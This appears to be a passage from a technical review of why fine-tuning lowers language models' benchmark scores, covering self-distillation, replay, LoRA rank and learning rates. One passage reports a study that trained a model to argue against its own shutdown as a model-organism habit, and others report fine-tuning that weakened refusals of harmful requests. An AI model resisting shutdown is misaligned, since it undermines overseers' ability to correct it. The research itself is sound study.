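They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of MMLU questions. In both sets, the correct letters for familiar questions were evenly distributed. For unfamiliar questions, one set had all four letters in equal shares and the other had half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of letters in its own training set's unfamiliar questions. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions. Because the two sets differed only in the responses to unfamiliar examples, this experiment isolates the influence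 of unknown material much better than the DBpedia runs do.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues on trivia questions suggests why Pletenev and colleagues' model stopped refusing. When Kang and colleagues changed the responses to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model learned to say so on unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" responses at random, how often the model gave this response no longer depended on whether it knew the answer. Refusals can therefore survive fine-tuning if the dataset includes them as responses to unfamiliar questions.

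The blind-guess account fits the repeated answers less well. Among the 409 facts that the model lost after training on ten, 29% of the new answers were heavily repeated ones such as Alençon, but only 4% were answers from the training set, so most of the repeated answers must have come from elsewhere. Blind guessing also doesn't necessarily lower MMLU accuracy. If the four letters are equally common as correct answers, a model that always guesses B or C is right 25% of the time, the same as with any other guess. Guessing lowers accuracy only on questions where it overrides partial knowledge.

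#### New facts under milder settings

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on 400 questions about news from after its training cutoff. They used LoRA at rank 64, an ordinary learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and four epochs, about 52 steps in all. Accuracy on reworded versions of these questions rose from 0.25% to 48.25%. Zero-shot MMLU fell by 2.0 points, or about 281 questions, which is more than five standard errors even if a fifth of the answers changed.

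Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on 4,046 examples of tool use, which require it to write a correctly formatted request to another program. It could already do about half of these tasks. This training took roughly ten times as many steps as training on the news but lowered MMLU by only 0.5 points. This suggests that unknown facts do particular harm, but the pattern did not hold for every model. With full fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base also lost more from the news than from tool use (4.1 points against 2.4), but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost less (0.6 against 1.1). The two datasets differ in the form and length of their responses as well as in knowledge.

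The effect on TruthfulQA is much larger and more consistent. All three models lost 16 to 22 points after the news training, while the Llama model lost less than half a point after the tool-use training. Learning to answer every question briefly and confidently might make a model more likely to repeat familiar falsehoods. That would also explain why the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, lost as much as the chat models, which had already been trained to be cautious.

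### Responses the model would not write

Self-distillation reduces authorship mismatch by having the model write its own training data. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, developed an early version:

1. Give the model an instruction together with the dataset's response, and ask it to use that response as a guide in writing its own.
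2. Check the new response where a simple check exists. For mathematics problems, they compared the final answers and kept the original response if these differed.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten responses in the usual way.

The loss function is unchanged, but the model already assigns the target text a fairly high probability, so the weights need to change less to fit it.

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with LoRA on Llama-2-7B-chat. Training on 2,000 Dolly examples lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 29.4% to 15.9%. Training with rewritten responses lowered it only to 24.3% or 26.3%, depending on the wording of the rewriting prompt. They also had GPT-4 compare the model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's data. The model won 66.0% of the comparisons before training on Alpaca, 27.6% afterward, and 65.1% when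 trained instead on its own rewritten version of Alpaca.

MMLU scores hardly changed in either case. Yang and colleagues found only marginal changes on MMLU and four other tests of general knowledge after fine-tuning on a range of datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, so self-distillation had no MMLU loss to repair. Their results show that a single test can be misleading, since fine-tuning on Dolly nearly halved the model's accuracy in mathematics but left its general knowledge scores almost unchanged.

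When Yang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the original responses with ones rewritten by the model, accuracy on the other tasks rose steadily and the weights changed less. This supports their view that the gap between the training data and the model's own output causes forgetting. But a chat model's version of a terse response may also be longer or contain more reasoning steps, so the change in either format or authorship could have preserved accuracy on mathematics.

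#### The same content from different writers

A July 2026 experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of who writes the training responses. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals and to argue against its own shutdown. GPT-4.1 drafted all the responses. Then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B itself rewrote the drafts to make the reasons more explicit. Both versions used the same prompts, drafts and LoRA settings.

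The test of general ability was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The base model scored about 73 to 74%. After training on its own rewrites it scored 67 to 69%, and after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 it scored 57 to 60%, a drop roughly two to three times as large. A single score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, but the gap appeared for both habits and in averages over three seeds.

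Text from Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model in the student's own family, did no more damage than the student's own text, so a stronger writer is not harmful in itself. The damage correlated with how improbable the text was under the student model, but De la Fuente and Conmy point out that the writers differed in other ways too. Their work with the larger Qwen3-32B provides more direct evidence. Training it on 9,963 responses by Claude Opus lowered its GPQA accuracy from about 70% to 48%. When they excluded the 5% of tokens least likely under the base model from the loss, accuracy reached 63%. Those tokens remained in the model's input, but it was no longer trained to predict them.

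On a 400-question subset of MMLU, however, de la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference between training on text written by the student and training on text written by GPT-4.1. If a tenth of the answers differed, the standard error of that comparison would be 1.6 points, so they could have missed a difference of about three points. They would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one on GPQA.

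The student's own rewrites reduced the authorship mismatch but instilled both habits more weakly than GPT-4.1's rewrites did. Some of the preserved ability may therefore reflect a smaller change in behaviour.

#### Softer targets for the same text

Shenfeld and colleagues introduced another form of self-distillation in early 2026. The model, seeing only the question, writes a response during training. A second copy, which also has the reference response in its prompt, then supplies probabilities for every token of what the first copy wrote. Zhu and colleagues' October 2026 successor, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), uses the same two copies but skips the writing. It works through the reference response token by token, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and trains the copy without the reference (the student) to match the probabilities of the copy that has it (the teacher). The loss for a response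 of T tokens is

L = (1/T) Σₜ KL(π_teacher(· | x, y, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Here x is the question, y is the reference response, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. After each step, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's.

Ordinary fine-tuning treats the token in the reference response as the only right one. The teacher usually gives that token a high probability too, but leaves some probability for alternatives that are likely under the model. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at positions where the teacher's prediction was uncertain. The average probability of the reference token was 0.10 before training, 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.86 after GCD. GCD changes the training targets but not who wrote the text, so it is an indirect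 test of authorship mismatch.

Zhu and colleagues used LoRA on two of their four models. All scores are percentages, and the new task is either tool use or news questions.

| Model and training data | Test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shenfeld and colleagues' method | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tool use | New task | 52.57 | 65.98 | 35.05 | 67.01 |
| | MMLU | 68.27 | 67.74 | 68.19 | 68.03 |
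| | TruthfulQA | 54.52 | 54.09 | 54.71 | 55.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, news | New task | 0.25 | 48.25 | 5.75 | 45.75 |
| | MMLU | 68.27 | 66.27 | 67.81 | 67.02 |
| | TruthfulQA | 54.52 | 38.48 | 53.44 | 40.21 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, tool use | New task | 55.67 | 62.89 | 63.92 | 64.95 |
| | MMLU | 74.55 | 72.98 | 73.86 | 73.22 |
| | TruthfulQA | 52.28 | 50.82 | 53.67 | 50.28 |

GCD preserved 0.2 to 0.8 points more MMLU accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all three cases. If a tenth of the answers changed, the difference is only about one standard error after tool-use training and close to three (105 questions) after news training, though the model trained with GCD also learned slightly less of the news. GCD recovered hardly any of the TruthfulQA loss. Shenfeld and colleagues' method had the highest score in five of the six MMLU and TruthfulQA comparisons. However, the Llama model trained with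 it learned almost none of the news and became worse at tool use, so the good retention on that model is weak evidence that the method prevents forgetting.

A badly chosen learning rate could cause such a failure, so Zhu and colleagues tried the rival method at several rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. GCD, at its single reported rate, gave higher accuracy on the news than the rival method did at any of these rates. The sweep measured only accuracy on the news, and they did not run one for ordinary fine-tuning, so a lower learning rate might give ordinary fine-tuning the same small MMLU advantage. They repeated the tool-use training with five seeds on three of the models but report only accuracy on the new task, so the variation in MMLU between runs is unknown.

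### Prose, letters and unfinished answers

To isolate the effect of format, one could train two copies of a model on the same facts, one on sentences and the other on lettered questions, and compare their MMLU accuracy. The available evidence is less direct. Mai (2025), in *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1.2 billion weights on 2,000 Alpaca examples, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the base weights. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 33.5% to 3.7%, while accuracy on HellaSwag stayed at about 61%. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, whereas HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to given endings. A switch to short, Alpaca-style answers could therefore lower accuracy on GSM8K without affecting HellaSwag.

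The fall in the GSM8K score could also have other causes, since Mai did not vary the data. Mai says the starting point was the raw pretrained model, but 33.5% on GSM8K would be surprisingly high for a raw model of that size. If the first score came from the chat version, most of the fall would reflect a difference between two models. The same run lowered the score on MMLU's computer science questions from 47% to 34%, but each score has a standard error of about five points, so this is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

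De la Fuente and Conmy separated unfinished answers from wrong ones. After full fine-tuning on the Claude Opus responses, Qwen3-32B scored 50.5% on GPQA and reached a final answer on only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before. Failure to finish explains only part of the loss, because the base model did better on the questions that the trained model finished. Dividing the score by the completion rate suggests that the trained model was right on 71% of those questions, about the same as the base model's overall accuracy, but they were easier than the unfinished ones. A longer limit on the response did not help, because the model either answered early or never did.

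They also noticed that the training template affected accuracy. Some of their examples contained written reasoning and others did not. When they formatted both kinds the same way, the model could learn to leave its reasoning section empty, and its GPQA accuracy fell. The examples were the same, so the drop is almost entirely an effect of the format, but they don't report its size.

### Mixing in general text

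Replay means adding general examples to the fine-tuning data so that training also rewards what the model could already do. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay is needed in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including Wikipedia, emails, computer code and mathematics problems. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and 0 to 5% of each training mixture came from the original pretraining data. Adding 1% prevented most of the forgetting, with hardly any effect on how well the models learned the new text.

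Their measure of forgetting was the loss on pretraining text, which over 1,500 runs closely followed the formula

loss after = loss before + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E.

D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights in the model and p the share of pretraining data in the mixture. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to each kind of text. In the formula, adding pretraining data has the same effect as making the model larger. For scientific papers from arXiv, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so a 1% share of pretraining data divides the middle term by (1 + 5.44)^0.74, or about 4. The same share divides it by about 28 for mathematics problems, which were very unlike the pretraining data, and by only about 2 for Wikipedia. Text further from the pretraining data caused more forgetting and gained more from replay, which is consistent with an explanation based on mismatch.

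Bethune and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data led to more forgetting, even though small datasets are easier to memorise. They always measured the model when its loss on unseen fine-tuning text was lowest, before overfitting began to raise it. Models trained on larger datasets took longer to reach that point and moved further from their starting weights before they did. A model can therefore forget a good deal while still improving at its new task, and early stopping does not prevent this.

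They studied only full fine-tuning on continuous text and did not run MMLU, so the 1% figure may not apply to LoRA on instruction data. Developers who fine-tune open models also often lack the original pretraining data. De la Fuente and Conmy used a substitute that any developer can make. They had Qwen3-32B answer 2,956 general Alpaca-style instructions and mixed these with the 9,963 Claude Opus examples, so that replay made up 23% of the data. With LoRA, GPQA accuracy averaged 68.7% over three seeds, compared with 70% for the base model and 48% without replay.

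Replay data protected the model much better when the model had written the answers itself. GPQA accuracy was 71.7% with Qwen's own answers to the general instructions, compared with 38.9% when Claude Sonnet answered the same instructions. Much of the gap came from unfinished responses, because the model reached a final answer on 99.0% of the questions after training on its own text but on only 52.5% after training on Sonnet's. General topics alone were therefore not enough to protect the model. This may help explain why adding known facts was such unreliable protection in Pletenev and colleagues' experiment. The model knew the facts, but they were presented as terse answers of a kind that a chat model would seldom write.

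The timing of the replay data also mattered. The Claude Opus examples were meant to make the model less likely to take harmful actions in simulated scenarios, and they reduced the rate of such actions from over 40% to about 2%. With replay data mixed in from the start, the rate was 4%. When de la Fuente and Conmy instead added the replay data after the main training, GPQA accuracy recovered just as well, but the later training on general text also undid the intended effect of the fine-tuning, and the rate of harmful actions returned to 41%.

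### What mismatch explains

Authorship mismatch explains a large part of the losses on tests where a model must write out its reasoning. Changing who wrote the training text, masking its most surprising tokens, and adding text written by the model itself each changed the size of those losses. But these changes barely affected scores on MMLU, where the model answers with a single letter. The tiny change in Lin and colleagues' Alpaca experiment is consistent with Yang and colleagues' flat MMLU scores, and neither result gives much reason to think that mismatch with an ordinary instruction dataset lowers MMLU scores by many points.

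Unknown facts are the more likely cause of an MMLU drop, and training on 400 of them was enough to lower the score by two points. They also explain the lost refusals, but not why ten facts did more damage than a hundred, or why adding familiar facts could make the loss four times as large. Mismatch also doesn't explain why the same tool-use data lowered MMLU by 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and only 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models differ, and Qwen3-8B-Base was also trained at four times the learning rate.

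## Experiments that change rank, learning rate and training length

Rank, learning rate and training length may also affect how much benchmark accuracy drops. Only experiments that keep the model and data fixed can isolate their effect.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In 2024 Biderman and colleagues trained the base model Llama-2-7B on two datasets that are larger and narrower in subject than Alpaca or Dolly. One has about 110,000 programming questions with answers, and the other, MetaMathQA, has 395,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. For full fine-tuning and each adapter rank, they trained separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs.

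They measured learning on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on GSM8K. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun), which are all multiple-choice, like MMLU. The table shows this average after training on code, with HumanEval accuracy in the last column.

| Trained on code | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | HumanEval, 4 epochs |
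|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 65.3% | 64.8% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 63.2% | 58.0% | 51.0% | 41.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 65.5% | 65.9% | 63.1% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 49.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.5% | 57.9% | 51.2% | 44.6% | 41.4% | 47.0% |

After 16 epochs, average accuracy on general benchmarks had fallen to 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 51.0% with LoRA at rank 64. The LoRA adapters hardly changed the average in the first two epochs, but it then fell by about 14 points at ranks 64 and 256, so LoRA delayed the loss more than it prevented it.

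A model that learns less usually also forgets less, so the fairest comparison is between models that learned the same amount. On code, at least, LoRA preserved much more general ability than full fine-tuning at the same level of learning. Full fine-tuning took eight epochs to reach 49.7% on HumanEval, with a general average of 44.6%. The rank-256 adapter reached 49.8% after four epochs, with a general average of 63.1%, 18.5 points higher.

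On mathematics it had no such advantage. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy, then the general average.

| Trained on mathematics | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44.7 / 62.8 | 58.0 / 61.6 | 56.9 / 59.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 52.7 / 61.7 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 59.5 / 56.8 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 55.7 / 61.3 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 59.4 / 56.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.4 / 59.8 | 64.2 / 59.0 | 59.9 / 55.9 |

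At the end of training, LoRA at rank 256 was within one percentage point of full fine-tuning on both the general average and GSM8K. Full fine-tuning for two epochs gave the same general average as four epochs of LoRA at rank 256 (59.9%) and a slightly higher GSM8K score (64.1% against 62.5%). The GSM8K difference is about 21 of 1,319 problems, which is little more than one standard error if the two models differ in correctness on a fifth of the problems.

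The mathematics runs also show that forgetting began before overfitting. Up to the fourth epoch, the models lost general accuracy while still improving on unseen mathematics problems. Between the fourth and sixteenth epochs, all four models got worse at both. The late decline on GSM8K looks like overfitting in the strict sense, but confirming this would require the training losses.

Full fine-tuning on code lowered general benchmark accuracy far more than full fine-tuning on mathematics did. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because code differs more from the pretraining text. The learning rate may also have contributed, because in their preliminary sweep the best rate for full fine-tuning was five times higher on code (5 × 10⁻⁵) than on mathematics (10⁻⁵).

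### What a higher rank changes

A higher rank gives an adapter more room to store what it learns, but depending on α it can also make each update larger. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from an AI company, explains why. The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. The adapter therefore changes the layer's weights by

(α/r)(b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ).

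All r terms start from the same random distribution, so each has the same expected value after the first training step. Dividing their sum by r gives their average, so if α is constant, the expected first change to the layer is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines used α = 32 and found that the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

Biderman and colleagues set α = 2r, which cancels the division by r, so the expected first change grows in proportion to the rank. They halved the learning rate at rank 256 because training had become unstable, but the expected first change was still about eight times as large as at rank 16. Their high-rank adapters may have caused more forgetting partly because each step changed the model more. Setting α = 2r was reasonable because, at rank 256, α = 512 gave clearly better HumanEval scores than α = 256 or α = 32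 at every learning rate they tried. Measuring forgetting across ranks with α held constant would separate the effect of rank from that of step size.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset. They swept the learning rate separately for each condition. On small and medium datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, possibly because they had run out of capacity. Adapters with higher ranks fell behind later. This fits the code results, where rank 16 learned much less than rank 256.

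To match full fine-tuning, LoRA needed about ten times the learning rate and adapters on the feed-forward matrices. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with the same number of trainable weights. The LoRA Dropout experiment on Alpaca used attention-only adapters, which is another sign that its training was mild.

Thinking Machines scored these runs by their loss on the new data, which does not measure how much general ability each model kept. The code and mathematics results show that when LoRA and full fine-tuning have learned equally well, LoRA can forget much less or about as much.

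### A broad instruction mixture

Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tülu-v2-mix, which combines about 326,000 conversations, reasoning problems, science questions and pieces of code. This dataset is six times as large as Alpaca but closer to it in variety. This time they tested the models on MMLU.

| Trained on Tülu-v2-mix | MMLU, 2 epochs | MMLU, 4 epochs | MMLU, 6 epochs | General average, 2 epochs | General average, 6 epochs |
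|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 50.3% | 50.9% | 50.4% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 50.2% | 49.6% | 49.2% | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.7% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 66.0% | 62.1% |

Both LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the MMLU score above the base model's. Between the second and sixth epochs, the score rose by 1.3 points at rank 16 and fell by 1.0 at rank 256. The final gap between the two ranks was 1.2 points, or about 170 questions, which is more than three standard errors even if the two models differed on a fifth of the answers. A high rank may therefore be slightly harmful in long training, but each setting was run only once.

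Full fine-tuning lowered the general average by 3.9 points over the same four epochs but MMLU by only 0.5, so a model's MMLU score can stay nearly the same even when its accuracy falls on other multiple-choice tests. On this dataset, GPT-4 rated the rank-16 model's conversations about as highly as those of the fully fine-tuned model, although the rank-16 model did somewhat worse on GSM8K.

### Weight decay and attention dropout

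If LoRA protects general ability by restricting training, ordinary regularisers might do the same. Biderman and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on the code data with weight decay (5 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴) or attention dropout (5% or 10%), which randomly ignores some of the links between tokens during training. All four versions learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning without a regulariser, except that the models with weight decay got worse in the runs of 8 and 16 epochs. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as any of them and forgot far less.

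The comparison applied these regularisers to full fine-tuning, so it does not show that weight decay or dropout fails inside an adapter. Weight decay pulls a LoRA model back towards the base model, but in full fine-tuning it shrinks the pretrained weights and so moves the model away from the base model.

The adapters in this comparison also used 5% dropout and no weight decay. There was no LoRA run with zero dropout, so the results can't show how much dropout contributed to LoRA's advantage. An experiment on regularising adapters would have to vary dropout and weight decay within LoRA while keeping rank and learning rate fixed.

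### A forgetting law for LoRA

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) looked for a formula that predicts how much a LoRA model forgets. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat with adapters of rank 8 to 256 on all attention and feed-forward matrices. Training lasted 260 steps of 32 examples each. The data was either OpenOrca, an instruction dataset with responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or news articles published after the model's release. No example was repeated, so the models had little chance to overfit.

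Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how far the fine-tuned model departs from the base model's own predictions:

1. Run the base model on Wikipedia text and record the next token it predicts at each position.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same text.
3. Calculate the fine-tuned model's average loss, treating the base model's predictions as the correct tokens.

This loss, L_f, is above zero even before training, because the base model never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. It rises when fine-tuning shifts probability to tokens that the base model gave lower probability, even if those tokens are better.

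Forgetting turned out to rise in a nearly straight line as the loss on the fine-tuning data, L_ft, fell:

L_f = s − c·L_ft.

For OpenOrca, s is 2.05 and c is 1.73. If training lowers the fine-tuning loss from 0.75 to 0.65, forgetting rises from about 0.75 to 0.92. The geometric mean probability that the fine-tuned model gives the base model's chosen token then falls from about 47% to 40%. For the news articles, c is 1.06, so the same improvement in fine-tuning loss increases forgetting less. The line accounted for about 95% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97% on the news articles.

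Another formula predicts forgetting from the number of trainable weights, P, and the number of training steps, N:

L_f = F − k[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ.

For OpenOrca, the constants are roughly F = 0.986, k = 0.0035, a = 388,000, b = 23.6, α = 0.035, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69. Here α is an exponent, unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant. A rank-8 adapter has about 20 million trainable weights in this setup, and the formula gives it a forgetting loss of 0.82 after 130 steps. Doubling the training to 260 steps raises the loss to 0.87, while raising the rank to 256 at 130 steps gives 0.89. A 32-fold increase in rank therefore increases forgetting only slightly more than doubling the steps does, so changing the rank is a weak way to control forgetting.

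Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor changing the number of trainable weights can avoid forgetting if the model is to reach a given fine-tuning loss. The straight line is less reliable for other kinds of training. Across a set of methods that included training only the top three layers, it accounted for 19% of the variation, while the formula with P and N accounted for 87%. Neither formula includes the learning rate.

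The law also predicts changes in a model's answers better than changes in its accuracy. After 200 training steps on OpenOrca, a model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model chose a different answer from the base model on 32.8% of the questions. Some of those changes were from one wrong answer to another, but the assumption that a tenth of answers switch between right and wrong may still often be an underestimate.

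Even at rank 8, which caused the least forgetting, training weakened the model's refusals. The base model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, but it refused only 24 after training on the news and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

### A lower learning rate

Two later studies found that a lower learning rate can greatly reduce forgetting while the model learns almost as much. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 10,100 clinical calculations with worked solutions. They measured general ability by the average score on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. For each run, they used the checkpoint that did best on the clinical task.

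Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions, tool use or US bar exam questions. They varied both the learning rate and the batch size, and measured nine kinds of general ability. The next table compares their results with Biderman and colleagues'. It shows how much general accuracy each gentler setting saved and how accuracy on the new task changed. Because the general tests differ between studies, the two figures are best compared within a row.

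| Study and data | Change of setting | General accuracy | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, code, 4 epochs | Full fine-tuning to LoRA at rank 256 | +11.9 points | +2.8 points |
| same | LoRA at rank 256 to rank 16 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Biderman and colleagues, mathematics, rank 256 | 16 epochs to 4 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| same | 4 epochs to 1 | +1.4 | −6.8 |
| Lin, Wang and colleagues, clinical calculations, average of three models | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ | +31.2 | −2.4 |
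| Joshi and colleagues, chemistry | Settings chosen for learning alone to settings chosen for learning and retention | +7.1 | −2.2 |
| Joshi and colleagues, tool use | Lower learning rate and smaller batches | +9.3 | −1.0 |
| Joshi and colleagues, bar exam | Best settings for learning to best settings that lose at most 2 points of general accuracy | about +8 | −16.0 |

Lower rank, a lower learning rate and shorter training all act as regularisers, but they differ greatly in how much new-task accuracy they lose to preserve general accuracy. Stopping before accuracy on the new task begins to fall loses none of it, while stopping even earlier preserves little general accuracy and loses much more on the task. On code, reducing the rank from 256 to 16 lost too much task accuracy for the general accuracy it preserved. Lowering the learning rate usually gave the best trade-off, but it failed on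 the bar exam, where the model could not learn much without forgetting.

These results also limit Kalajdzievski's conclusion. More learning may always bring more forgetting at a fixed learning rate, but changing the rate can change that relationship. Joshi and colleagues couldn't distinguish the runs with severe forgetting from the others by their training loss or by how far the weights had moved, so a developer can't rely on the training curve to detect severe forgetting.

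Most of the damage was in tests that require written answers. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA stayed comparatively stable in Joshi and colleagues' runs. Lin, Wang and colleagues likewise found that their higher learning rate lowered the average score on MMLU and four other multiple-choice tests less than it lowered scores in mathematics and programming. A learning rate that makes a model's written solutions much worse may therefore have little effect on its MMLU score.

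Smaller batches gave the model more steps per epoch. At learning rates low enough to avoid severe forgetting, the model generally learned as much with smaller batches as with larger ones, or more, without forgetting more. This may also apply to LoRA, since Thinking Machines found that, at every rank, large batches slowed LoRA's learning more than they slowed full fine-tuning.

It is uncertain how far the learning-rate results carry over to LoRA. Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA. Lin, Wang and colleagues did, but at the same two rates they used for full fine-tuning, both well below the range in which LoRA usually learns well. Models trained with LoRA averaged 18% accuracy on the clinical task at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one, compared with 53% and 56% for full fine-tuning. The two Qwen models kept much of their general ability with LoRA, but they also learned little of the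 clinical task.

Gemma3-4B's general accuracy with LoRA was 12.41% at both learning rates, compared with 67% after full fine-tuning at the lower rate. Gradual forgetting is unlikely to produce two identical scores, so badly formatted answers or an evaluation error are more plausible causes. A useful test would compare LoRA at learning rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, with enough epochs at each to learn the task.

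### Small rates and short training

A low learning rate needs long training to work. With Gemma3-4B, Lin, Wang and colleagues got the best clinical score at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ only around the twelfth epoch. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that short training at a low rate can make results worse. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. The model got much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions and answering open-ended requests, and a smaller learning rate made this pattern more pronounced.

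This seems to contradict the finding that smaller rates protect general ability, but the two experiments differ in almost everything else.

| | Lin, Wang and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 to 4 billion weights, including the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 14 billion weights in the main test, raw pretrained model |
| Responses in the data | Worked clinical calculations | Long reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens |
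| Learning rates | 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a smaller one |
| Time of the test | At the best score on the new task | After one epoch |
| Main concern | Keeping abilities the model already has | Gaining abilities beyond mathematics |

The difference in timing probably matters most. When Ren and colleagues extended training to eight epochs, many scores fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. MMLU-Pro accuracy ended at 74.4%, up from 61.8%, and instruction following at 68.9%, up from 64.2%. Early in training, the models wrote very long responses that often pursued unproductive ideas, and the responses became shorter as accuracy recovered. A smaller learning rate would keep a model in this early phase for longer, so a test after one epoch would measure its accuracy before it recovered.

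Repeating examples did little harm. Ren and colleagues trained one model for eight epochs on about 2,500 examples and another for one epoch on all 20,480, using the same number of steps. The model trained on the smaller set scored higher on MMLU-Pro (73.6% against 70.5%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (59.9% against 46.8%), though slightly lower on one truthfulness test. Broad losses that included mathematics appeared only in the most aggressive run, which lasted 16 epochs at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴. These results are evidence against memorisation as the usual cause of benchmark drops, at least for long reasoning data. Models may overfit sooner on short Alpaca responses, which are easier to fit.

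In the same Qwen3 family, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models recovered less fully than the largest, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or lost accuracy on every test, even late in training. This lends some support to Franklin's suggestion that TinyLlama was too small to learn from new instruction data without losing accuracy elsewhere.

A developer who lowers the learning rate has to train until the model has learned the new task and check its general ability separately. A few tests can be enough for that check. Using only MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests, Joshi and colleagues selected the same settings for the tool-use and bar exam data as they did with all nine kinds of test.

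## Studies of where in the trained weights the loss arises

Joshi and colleagues could not identify the runs with severe forgetting by how far the weights had moved. Which weights moved, and in which directions, may matter more than the total distance. Comparing the weights of many trained models can show only correlations, because aggressive training changes many properties of a model at once. Researchers get stronger evidence by undoing or preventing one part of the change and measuring forgetting again.

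### Singular value decomposition

Most of these studies rely on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into simple pieces ordered by size. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (3x₂, x₁). It sends the input direction (0, 1) to the output direction (1, 0) and stretches it by a factor of 3, and it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) without stretching it. The singular values are these stretch factors, 3 and 1. The pieces of a matrix with large singular values can affect a layer's output the most.

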